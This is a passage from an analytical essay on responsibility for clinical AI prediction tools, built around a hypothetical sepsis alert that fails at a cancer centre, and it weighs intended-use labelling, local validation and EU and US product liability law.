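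Old records can be good evidence for an intended use if they come from patients like those in the declared population, although they cannot show how staff will respond to the device. To check whether the patients match, a buyer mainly needs to know where the developer tested the device and on whom.

Reporting on sites has improved. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, repeated the Stanford count by having a language model read 1,227 summaries. The share that mentioned testing at several sites rose from 20% to over 50%. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because in a human check, about 15% of the summaries that the model had marked as multi-site did not qualify. A summary may also mention several sites without giving details. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled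 Medical Devices*, found the number of sites for only 18% of 691 devices cleared by July 2023. The median for those devices was four sites.

Information about patients is scarcer. Lin and colleagues could find the demographic make-up of the test population for 4.5% of devices. Developers reported separate results by sex, age, race or another trait for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19% of those cleared later. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Windecker, Baj and colleagues looked at 903 devices. The developers of 24% of them explicitly stated that they had done no clinical performance study. Of the 505 devices with such a study, 29% had separate information on men and women, and 23% had information on age groups.

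Journal articles usually do not supply the missing information. Walston and colleagues examined 545 published validation studies of commercial radiology products, and only 77 gave both patient numbers and results for groups defined by sex, age or race. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to give results by group.

Developers may also test a device on a narrower population than the one it is later used on. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues could link only 34 devices to registered trials. Of the 12 cardiovascular trials, 42% excluded pregnant women, although hospitals may use such devices in obstetric emergencies. The researchers caution that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight, because some FDA monitoring is not public. Most of the devices in these reviews analyze medical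 images, so the percentages may not hold for sepsis alerts. Still, a hospital cannot tell whether its patients resemble the test population if nobody has published who was in the test.

### Narrower labels and staged release

Supporters of the intended-use standard can accept these findings and answer that developers should write better declarations. The FDA notes in its draft guidance that poor results in a patient group may narrow the intended population. It also asks for labels that list the study sites, results by patient group and by site, all known limitations, and performance at each threshold a hospital can choose. With such a label, the cancer centre could have seen the 15 catches out of 30.

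A developer could also start with hospitals like those in its test and widen the declaration as results come in. US law already allows something similar for changes to the software. The developer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing what it will modify and how it will assess each modification, and can then make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on such plans for AI devices. Such a plan seems well suited to retuning a model, but adding cancer centres to the declared population would change the claim itself, and by the supporters' reasoning the company would first need to test the alert on their patients.

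Staged release would have helped in the ten-hospital example. If the company had sold the alert to every hospital except the cancer centre, the nine would have caught 720 patients a year and the centre would have caught 60 without it, for a total of 780. That is ten more than with the alert at all ten. But the company would not have known in advance that the centre was better off without the alert. If the centre had been like the others, each year of delay would have meant 20 fewer patients caught there. Hospitals with unusual patients are also likely to wait longest.

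### The cancer centre under this standard

The cancer centre's patients are adult inpatients, so the company cannot claim that the centre used the alert on the wrong people. It could argue that it promised 80% for adult inpatients as a whole, and that a combined 77% across the ten hospitals is close enough. But a company that names a population invites every buyer who treats that population to rely on the product, and the FDA's draft treats poor results in one group as a possible reason to narrow the claim. If the alert scores cancer patients badly, it is defective as sold. The company could have avoided that verdict without changing the software, by testing on more cancer patients and excluding cancer centres from the label.

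The fall from 60 catches to 50 is harder to attribute, because it happened only when staff stopped looking for sick patients themselves. If the company had said the alert was meant to supplement normal observation, those staff would have been using it outside its intended use. But the company specified only "adult inpatients", which gives nurses no guidance on how much to rely on the absence of an alert.

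## The view that a system should be judged where it is used

The nine hospitals and the cancer centre bought the same alert for the same declared use, but it helped at the hospitals and did harm at the cancer centre. Some statisticians and clinicians conclude from results like these that a prediction model can be judged only at a given site and time. They think a hospital should therefore rely less on the developer's test and check how the model performs on its own patients.

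### Why a good test result does not last

Van Calster and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that researchers should stop calling any prediction model "externally valid", because patients and the measurements that go into the model differ from place to place and change over time.

One study included women with ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. Their mean age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the women had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The models in the study ranked patients better at the cancer centres (AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95) than at the other hospitals (0.85 to 0.93). By contrast, version 1 of Epic's sepsis model did worse where more patients had cancer, so a buyer cannot assume that specialist hospitals are harder for every model.

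A model also ranks patients less accurately when they are much alike, because it gives them similar risks. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the developers' data to 0.64 on new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more alike. A hospital that saw only the unadjusted figure might attribute the whole drop to faults in the models.

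Measurements vary because people and machines record the same thing differently. At 19 hospitals, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20% across clinicians. Some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted. A model that takes hormonal therapy as an input could therefore give two identical women different risks. More careful measurement does not always help, because a model trained on careless records may do worse on careful ones.

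A model's predictions can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. At the start of a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The predicted risk had grown from about 1.4 times the actual death rate to 2.7 times, while the model's AUROC showed no steady decline. Using a model can also make its predicted risks look too high, if staff treat the patients it flags and prevent some of the deaths.

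These examples rule out a permanent guarantee, but good evidence that a model works is still possible. Van Calster and colleagues accept that strong and consistent results from tens of varied sites would be reassuring, though they would not prove that the model will work at the next site. A developer with 30 such results has a much better case that its model is sound than a developer with three, and few people would demand certainty before calling a product sound.

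### Testing at every site, again and again

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that external validation has become the last test most models face, although researchers often choose the outside data because it is available, not because it resembles the patients the model will be used on. Many models also use information about how a hospital works, such as how it delivers care. Youssef and colleagues would want to know how a model for predicting readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

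In the scheme described by Youssef and colleagues, a hospital first runs the model on its own past records. It then runs the model silently, scoring current patients and storing the scores without showing them to staff. The hospital later compares the scores with what happened to the patients, tunes the model on the data from this period, and puts it into use. It repeats the tests at intervals because patients and practices keep changing. Software companies already maintain their models in much this way. Youssef and colleagues see Epic's decision to tune version 2 of its sepsis model at each hospital as a step toward this approach.

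They also say that only local testing can capture how staff respond to a model, which differs between teams. That is true of tests done after the model is switched on, but not of a silent run, in which staff don't see the alerts. In the ten-hospital example, a silent run would have shown the cancer centre how many septic patients the alert flags, but not that nurses would stop looking for the septic patients it missed.

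Local training also does not guarantee a good model. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that a locally trained sepsis model performed only moderately and raised many false alarms, and its results varied considerably with the definition of sepsis.

Van Calster and colleagues want external validation at more sites, as well as local tests. Their position is better for a buyer, because a hospital choosing among several sepsis alerts can't tune and silently run them all. It needs results from other hospitals to decide which one is worth a trial. Results from many sites may also show what kind of hospital a model suits, which no single hospital can learn from its own patients.

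### Local habits inside the model

An example by Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, shows why a model can depend heavily on the place where it was built. Hospital A, a large referral centre, builds a system that identifies patients at high risk of catching a contagious diarrhoeal infection, and the system helps staff to prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts it and gets poor results. Hospital A has a programme to control the use of antibiotics and hospital B does not. The system had learned to predict infections under that programme, which nobody had mentioned. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to stop using the system.

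Removing such local information may make a model's predictions worse everywhere. Many patients who die in intensive care do so after doctors stop treatment, so a model that predicts these deaths is largely predicting whose treatment will be stopped, which depends partly on local custom. Futoma and colleagues believe that the demand for models that work everywhere often produces models that work poorly at many sites, when a narrower model could have worked well at one. Their article is an opinion piece and its two hospitals are imaginary, so it shows how this trade-off can arise but not how often it does.

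They think some models are less tied to one site than others. Hospital A's system might work at hospital C, a neighbour with very similar practices. A model may also work at many sites if the signal is strong and the sites differ little. Their example of a task where this might be possible is using photographs of the eye to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes.

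### Eye screening in Thailand

Google tried such a system in Thai clinics, where nurses photograph the eyes of patients with diabetes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, interviewed nurses at 11 clinics and watched them work. Previously, nurses usually emailed the photographs to a specialist and waited one to two weeks for an answer. The new system could give an answer during the visit.

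However, the system rejected photographs below a certain quality to protect its accuracy. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, sometimes even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

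The model itself seems to have been good at reading the photographs it accepted. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai screening sites. The deep-learning system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and the two had almost the same specificity. The trial excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph, so these figures are weak evidence about patients for whom a clinic's equipment or lighting was the obstacle.

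Google's researchers also solved part of the problem without changing the model. Previously, all patients whose images were rejected were automatically referred. The researchers had eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, which spared some patients an unnecessary journey (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The trouble therefore lay more in the setting than in the model, but not entirely, because Google had chosen how sharp a photograph must be and the original study plan had sent every patient with a rejected image to a specialist. These choices depended on better lighting and a nearer specialist than many of these patients had. A clinic could buy a lamp but could not change the quality threshold. Some other obstacles were beyond the control of both the clinics and Google. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*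 (2022), a comment in The Lancet Digital Health, described slow internet and problems with cameras and their operators as having no validated solutions yet.

### Who answers when nobody adapted the model

If prediction models are local, a poor result at a new site may mean only that nobody fitted the model to that site. Hospital B used the same infection software that was preventing outbreaks at hospital A, so it would be strange to call the software defective only at hospital B. It is more accurate to call it unsuitable for hospital B, and unsuitability alone does not establish who is to blame.

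Hospital B is the obvious candidate to test the model, since it had both the model and the patients and could have run the model first without using its output in care. But holding the hospital to this is fair only if it knew it was responsible for testing and had the means to do it. Futoma and colleagues note that vendors often sell generic models as if they applied at every hospital, partly because this saves them the cost of tailoring. A vendor that saves money this way is in a weak position to complain that its customers did not tailor the model. Some products also allow little tailoring, as was the case with version 1 of Epic's sepsis model.

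The deployer could reasonably be responsible for the local work, and the developer for making it possible. The developer would have to say that local testing is necessary, let the hospital run the model silently, and disclose any local practices it knows the model depends on. Hospital B could then have asked about antibiotics before it switched the system on. If the model still did badly after both sides had done their work honestly, the hospital should leave it off, and no one would necessarily be at fault.

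In practice, someone other than the customer often fits the system to its setting. A consultant may set the cutoff, or the vendor's own staff may tune the model under the sales contract. Whoever does this work should answer for doing it badly, and a vendor that does it can hardly blame the customer for the result.

### Whether safety belongs to a model at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar claim about AI in general in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningless without a particular context. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any message about a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the language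 model has no access to, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

The essay gives less support to the makers of sepsis alerts than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents and bias. They say that studying the model makes sense when people rely too much on its flawed medical advice. An alert that ranks cancer patients badly is much closer to flawed advice than to misuse such as phishing.

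They also suggest why people like to think of safety as a property of models. If it were, a company would be liable only when its guarantee failed. They admit that without that simple rule, responsibility for misuse becomes "extremely messy". But they think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful use because developers profit from beneficial use.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either across the board. The cancer centre's problems support this view. If the alert misreads white-cell counts after chemotherapy, someone has to change the model. The hospital can correct a badly chosen cutoff itself, and nurses who have stopped looking for sick patients need different instructions.

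McDermid and colleagues distinguish upstream developers of general-purpose AI models from downstream safety engineers. The developers test what a model can do, usually without a particular use in mind. The engineers start from the setting where it will be used and ask what could hurt someone there. The two groups can judge the same number differently. Attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions may succeed tens of percent of the time in upstream tests, while a safety engineer may be aiming for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Whether the upstream figure is tolerable depends on what the model is for.

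The researchers propose that developers pass on the general ways a model goes wrong, and that engineers then work out what each would mean in a given place. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, engineers would replace "the data may differ", which is too vague to act on, with specific questions. They would ask whether the road signs differ, whether the same sign means the same thing, and whether signs are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. A sepsis company could similarly tell hospitals how heavily its model relies on white-cell counts, and the cancer centre's doctors would know at once why that was a problem. McDermid and colleagues say that applying the method to general-purpose models needs further research.

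Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that general-purpose chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. When volunteers asked them for help, the results were worse than with a Google search because of how the volunteers phrased their questions. Testing the chatbots alone therefore greatly overstated how well they would help those volunteers.

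### A model that travelled well

Sepsis Watch is a counterexample to the claim that all models are local. Duke University in North Carolina built the model on its own patients' records from 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96, compared with 0.88 in an internal test at Duke and 0.94 on later Duke patients. The model therefore lost little or none of its ability to rank patients by risk, despite the move to another state, a gap of about five years and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

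An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also shows what the alerts would have been like at each department.

| Emergency department | AUROC | Sensitivity if 20% of alerts are right | Share of alerts that are right if sensitivity is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.92 | 76% | 24% |
| Barberton | 0.91 | 71% | 23% |
| Green (standalone) | 0.96 | 27% | 16% |
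| Wadsworth (standalone) | 0.93 | 61% | 20% |

Of the four departments, Green had the best AUROC. Yet if every department had required one alert in five to be correct, the system would have caught only 27% of septic patients in time at Green, against 76% at Akron City, probably because sepsis was rarer at Green. The system still ranked patients well by risk there, but a manager at Green would have had to accept more false alarms than one at Akron City or miss most of the cases. Valan and colleagues recommend a silent trial with front-line staff before anyone sets the alert threshold.

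They had also used old records. A researcher told STAT News in *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025) that to use the model on current patients, a hospital's technicians have to build new connections to live data, which can differ greatly from stored data. The test at Summa was not independent either, since Duke's staff took part, and it covered only one health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis research, describes such strong results across health systems as uncommon.

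But even one success of this kind weakens the excuse that all models are local. A developer whose model ranks patients badly at a new hospital cannot rely on that excuse alone, because a rival's model has ranked patients well far from where it was built. The excuse is more convincing when the complaint is about thresholds and the number of alerts, which varied even among Summa's four departments.

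### Less accurate than advertised, and perhaps still useful

Local accuracy can also be the wrong thing to measure. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency departments in a large children's health system. The software alerted a nurse when a child's score passed the threshold, and the team met briefly to discuss possible sepsis. The model was less accurate there than its vendor had reported.

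Care nevertheless got somewhat faster. The researchers compared 741 children with sepsis before the system arrived with 1,114 afterwards. The average time to a first dose of fluids fell by about 17 minutes. The time to antibiotics fell from 112 minutes to 102, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The 30-day death rate fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could easily be chance.

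A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of everything else that changed between 2021 and 2024, and the meetings may have done more good than the predictions. If the benefit is real, a hospital that had rejected the model for missing its advertised accuracy would have given up faster treatment. This is a good objection to judging a site's results against the vendor's figures, but it doesn't apply to judging a system where people use it, as long as the hospital compares care with and without the tool.

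Two objections to this view are harder to answer. Many hospitals lack the staff or records to test a model properly, so their patients would have the least protection if every site had to judge for itself. Separate local tests can also hide a common fault. If ten cancer centres each found that the same alert performed poorly, each might blame its own unusual patients, and nobody would learn that the model performs poorly for cancer patients in general.

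### The ten hospitals, judged one at a time

The alert is suitable for the nine hospitals under the place-of-use standard, because staff there catch more septic patients with it. It is unsuitable for the cancer centre as the centre uses it, because staff there catch 50 septic patients with the alert and 60 without it. The combined rate of 77% is irrelevant under this standard, because no patient is treated at all ten sites.

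The centre could have discovered this before buying anything. Suppose it had run the alert on a year of old records from before staff had an alert. Of 100 septic patients, staff had caught 60. The alert would have flagged 50, of whom staff had caught 35 and missed 15.

| | Alert flags the patient | Alert stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff caught the patient | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Staff missed the patient | 15 | 25 | 40 |
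| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Staff did better than the alert by ten patients, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A second year with the same pattern would lower that figure to about 3%. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases for an outside test, so two years of records would be about right for this hospital.

From the records, the centre could also have seen a better way to use the alert. It flagged 15 patients whom staff had missed. If nurses had kept doing their own checks and used the alert as an addition, the centre might have caught as many as 75 patients a year, even with a model that is mediocre on cancer.

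Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the centre, which switched on the alert without testing it and let its staff rely on it. The company is also partly responsible, because it sold the alert for all adult inpatients and never told customers to test it first. It also had results showing that the alert caught only 15 of 30 septic patients with cancer. If the company had shared these results and asked for a local trial, the centre would have little ground for complaint under the place-of-use standard.

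## The view that a system should be judged by what its users are entitled to expect

The company in the ten-hospital example described the intended patients in two words, and the cancer centre never tested the alert it bought. The nurses and patients had no part in either decision. Product liability law gives their position more weight. It requires manufacturers to pay for injuries their defective products cause, often even if the manufacturers were careful, and courts judge a product by the safety people may reasonably expect.

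Under this middle standard, a maker need not guarantee good results at every site, but it is responsible for the use it declared and any other use it could reasonably have foreseen. Under the intended-use standard, the children's hospital that installed an alert meant for adults had misused it. A court applying product liability law would also ask whether the company could have foreseen that use, for instance because its salespeople had been calling on children's hospitals.

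In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that debates about AI policy too often assume that the systems work and go straight to the ethics of using them. Some systems fail because they attempt an impossible task, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others have engineering faults, break down in conditions their makers had not prepared for, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. The researchers point out that consumer protection and product liability law already deal with products that do not work, so governments can act without first settling what ethical AI is.

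The alert worked badly for patients at the cancer centre, and the company had described it too broadly, but it works at nine hospitals out of ten. The law therefore needs a way to treat products that work for most people but not for others.

### The European test of defect

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 replaces a product liability law from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. A court has to consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in the article matter for AI:

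- how the maker presents the product, including its labels and instructions
- reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of any ability to go on learning after sale
- the specific needs of the group of users for whom the product is intended
- any failure to prevent damage, if preventing damage is the product's purpose

The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, help courts interpret this list. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, courts should consider what the public at large expects and disregard the beliefs of any particular person. The public can hardly expect a sepsis alert to catch everyone, so the 180 patients missed at the nine hospitals are weak evidence of a defect. But because cancer is common in hospitals, people could reasonably expect an alert sold for all adult inpatients to catch more than half of the septic patients who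 have it.

The company might reply that the alert benefits the public at large, and that 77% across ten hospitals is close to what it advertised. The reference to the needs of the intended group partly answers this, since the company sold the alert for use on adult inpatients, including cancer patients. But the article refers to the needs of "users", and nurses are the ones who use a sepsis alert. A lawyer for the patients would probably also rely on the general instruction to consider all the circumstances.

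The item about preventing damage helps the patients more. When a sepsis alert fails to fire, the direct cause of injury is the infection. But the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example of a product whose failure to prevent damage should count against it, and a sepsis alert has much the same purpose.

#### Nurses who stop checking

According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. Nurses who stop looking for sepsis because they have an alert are similar. Staff at all ten hospitals came to rely on the tool, so the company would struggle to call this behaviour unforeseeable. The drop from 60 catches to 50 at the cancer centre would then count against the product, even though the company never told anyone to stop checking.

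A warning would not necessarily protect the company from liability. Under the recitals, a maker cannot make a defective product safe by adding warnings, or avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Putting "accuracy may vary in patients with cancer" deep in the manual would help the company little if it went on selling to cancer centres. Excluding cancer centres from the intended use would help more, because the intended purpose affects what the public may expect. But if the company knew that cancer centres were still buying the alert, their use of it would remain foreseeable.

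#### Products that change after sale

According to the recitals, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This matters for models that keep learning while a hospital uses them. Modifications that the maker authorises are also treated as within its control, so a company that supplies a tool for tuning its model on local records could not easily avoid liability for the tuned copy.

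Article 7 bars courts from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists or is released later, so the success of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model would not by itself prove that version 1 was defective.

### Pacemakers with a potential defect

Boston Scientific, an American medical device maker, discovered that a component in some of its pacemakers might fail. The law firm Michelmores puts the risk at 17 to 20 times the normal level. The company offered replacements, and German health insurers then sued for the cost of the operations. Courthouse News reports that the removed pacemakers were destroyed without being tested, so nobody could say whether they had been faulty.

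In 2015 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled for the insurers on this point in Case C-503/13. It held that if devices in one production series have a potential defect, a court may treat any device in the series as defective without evidence that the particular device is. The judges stressed the patients' vulnerability and the devices' "abnormal potential for damage", as quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The maker must also pay for replacement when it is necessary to restore the safety that people are entitled to expect, according to the court's press release, *Quando um dispositivo médico apresenta um defeito potencial* (2015). The court was applying the 1985 law, but the new directive's recitals keep the idea of judging a whole production series.

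Copies of a program are more alike than pacemakers are, so if the alert scores cancer patients badly at the cancer centre because of how the company built it, the copies at the other nine hospitals have the same fault. Suppose 3% of the septic patients at those hospitals have cancer, as in the company's test. That is 27 people a year, and at 50% sensitivity the alert would miss 13 or 14 of them. These patients have the same grounds for complaint as those at the cancer centre, even though the alert performs well overall at their hospitals.

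The pacemaker ruling would do less for patients without cancer. Everyone with one of the suspect pacemakers faced a higher risk, and doctors could not tell whose would fail. But the sepsis alert's weakness affects patients with cancer, so a septic patient without cancer gains nothing by proving it. So it makes more sense to define the defect by the patients the model scores inaccurately than by the hospital where someone first notices the problem.

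The cancer centre itself could not use the directive to recover what it spent on the alert. The directive compensates people for death, injury and certain losses of property and data, and it excludes property used only for professional purposes. The centre would have to rely on its contract with the company.

### What an injured patient has to prove

Under Article 10 of the directive, a patient must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Someone who nearly died of sepsis is unlikely to know how the alert performed in the company's test. Article 9 therefore lets a patient with a plausible claim ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, as long as the request is necessary and proportionate and the court protects trade secrets. The patient would have an obvious reason to request the company's record showing that the alert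 caught only 15 of 30 septic patients with cancer.

A court must presume that the product is defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The product breaches mandatory safety rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act, that were meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

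The malfunction rule is of little use here, because the alert system is silent when it misses a septic patient, just as it is when it correctly ignores a healthy one. The patient may get more help from the presumption that applies when proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is complex. The patient then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

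#### Would the patient have been caught anyway?

The cancer centre's old records show why causation is difficult to prove. Of 100 septic patients, the alert would have missed 50. Staff working without the alert had caught 25 of those 50. Once staff rely on it, they miss all 50, so there is a 50% chance that they would otherwise have caught any given missed patient. That probability is just short of the standard where a court requires causation to be more likely than not.

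Comparing the alert with one that works as advertised changes the result. At 80% sensitivity, the alert would have caught 80 of the 100 patients. If these included the 50 it already catches, the other 30 would come from the 50 it now misses, so a missed patient would have had a 60% chance of being caught. This is probably the better comparison for a defect claim, since the patient has to show harm from the fault in the alert, not from the hospital's decision to buy one.

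Under Article 10, the patient may not need to make this argument. Once a court has found a defect, it presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, and untreated sepsis is an expected result of a faulty sepsis alert. The company could still try to show that earlier treatment would have made no difference.

### Defences, and the hospital's share of the blame

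A maker can avoid liability under Article 11 by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This standard is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own failure to look. Any competent researcher with enough records could have checked how the alert performed on cancer patients, and the company's own test results already pointed to a problem. If the alert truly caught 80% of septic patients with cancer, it would catch 15 or fewer out of 30 by chance in less than one test in 4,000.

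The defence might work for a disease that did not exist when the maker released its model. The maker of a sepsis model sold in 2019, for example, could not have tested it on patients with COVID-19. But the state of knowledge also counts while the product remains within the maker's control, which, according to the recitals, lasts as long as the maker can supply updates. The defence therefore becomes weaker once researchers have data on the new patients.

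The same idea restricts another defence, that the defect arose only after the sale. Makers of most products can use this defence, but a software maker cannot if the defect is due to the software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, while these remain within its control. EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, increasingly overestimated deaths as surgery improved. If a commercial model became inaccurate in the same way and caused injuries, its maker could not simply reply that the model had been accurate when sold.

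The defence of meeting official requirements is also narrow. The maker has to prove that complying with the law caused the defect, and a regulator's permission to sell the product is not enough.

The directive differs most from the place-of-use standard in how it treats the hospital. That standard put most of the responsibility on the cancer centre. Under Article 13, a maker's liability to the injured patient is not reduced because someone else's mistake also contributed to the harm. The maker also cannot limit this liability by contract, so a licence term requiring hospitals to test the alert first would not bind a patient. The company could try to recover part of the money from the hospital if national law allows it.

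This protects patients who cannot tell whether the company or the hospital made the decisive mistake. It also gives the hospital less reason to test, unless the company is likely to pursue it for a share of the damages. A company might respond by refusing to sell to hospitals with unusual patients. That would help patients at the cancer centre in this example, but hurt those at any unusual hospital where the alert would have helped.

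A hospital can also count as a manufacturer. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and a third party who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service takes on a manufacturer's liability. A hospital that builds its own sepsis model, as some advocates of local models would like, may therefore take on risks that a vendor would otherwise carry.

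### How far the new law has spread

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December, and older products remain under the 1985 directive. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, found in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had shown no public sign of progress.

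Germany has since finished as well. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, a consultation on a ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament. If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

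The rules will also differ somewhat between countries. The directive allows states to restrict the defence for undiscoverable risks, and Finland excludes it. Finland and Sweden have also proposed dropping the word "excessive" from the rule on excessive difficulties of proof, which might make it easier for patients to benefit from the presumption. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive permits this change.

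The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants to try again. The parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

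### American law: alternative designs and warnings

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Many courts consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement isn't binding unless a court adopts it.

Section 2 of the Restatement distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a bad seal on a pacemaker. The cancer centre received the software as the company had designed it, so it cannot claim a manufacturing defect.

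Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Consumer expectations are only one factor in judging a design. Earlier American law relied heavily on what an ordinary consumer would expect, and some states still use that test.

The patient therefore has to point to a better design that doesn't simply move the danger to someone else. Suppose the company could have trained the alert on more cancer patients, and the retrained version would catch 70 septic patients at the cancer centre but only 77 at each of the other nine hospitals. The table compares this version with one that lowers the cutoff only for patients with cancer. For simplicity, the table ignores the few cancer patients at the other nine hospitals.

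| Design | Caught at each of nine hospitals | Caught at the cancer centre | Caught at all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert as sold | 80 | 50 | 770 |
| Retrained on more cancer patients | 77 | 70 | 763 |
| Lower cutoff for cancer patients | 80 | 65 | 785 |

The retrained alert would catch 20 more patients at the cancer centre but 27 fewer elsewhere, so a court might well reject it as an alternative. The lower cutoff is a much stronger alternative, though it would cause more false alerts at the cancer centre, and the company could argue that nurses would start to ignore them. A patient's lawyer would need a statistician to test the alternatives on real records.

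#### Warnings for people who react unusually

A claim about warnings is simpler for the patient. The Restatement requires reasonable warnings about foreseeable risks. Under its commentary on allergies and other unusual reactions, a maker generally has to warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it. The commentary sets no fixed percentage, and a smaller number may be enough when the harm is more serious.

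People with cancer made up 3% of the septic patients in the company's test, and the possible harm was death. They are also easier to protect than people with an undiscovered allergy, since the hospital knows their diagnosis. On these facts, the company should have warned the hospitals. A warning would have allowed the cancer centre to keep up its own checks.

But the patient also has to show that the failure to warn caused the injury. It did not if the cancer centre's managers would have ignored a warning. Under the commentary, a maker should provide a safer design instead of a warning when it reasonably can, so the company could not rely on a warning if the lower cutoff was practical.

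### A design that is good for somebody

The Restatement has a special rule for prescription drugs and medical devices. Under section 6(c), the design is defective only if reasonable healthcare providers who knew the product's risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. A drug that harms one group therefore does not have a defective design if it benefits another group enough.

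The reasoning is that doctors can direct the drug to the patients it helps. If a court condemned the design because of its effects on other patients, those who need the drug might lose it. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the Restatement, defended the rule in *Drug Designs Are Different* (2001). They did not want courts to judge drugs against hypothetical alternatives, and they expected failure-to-warn claims to deal with most cases in which doctors lacked information.

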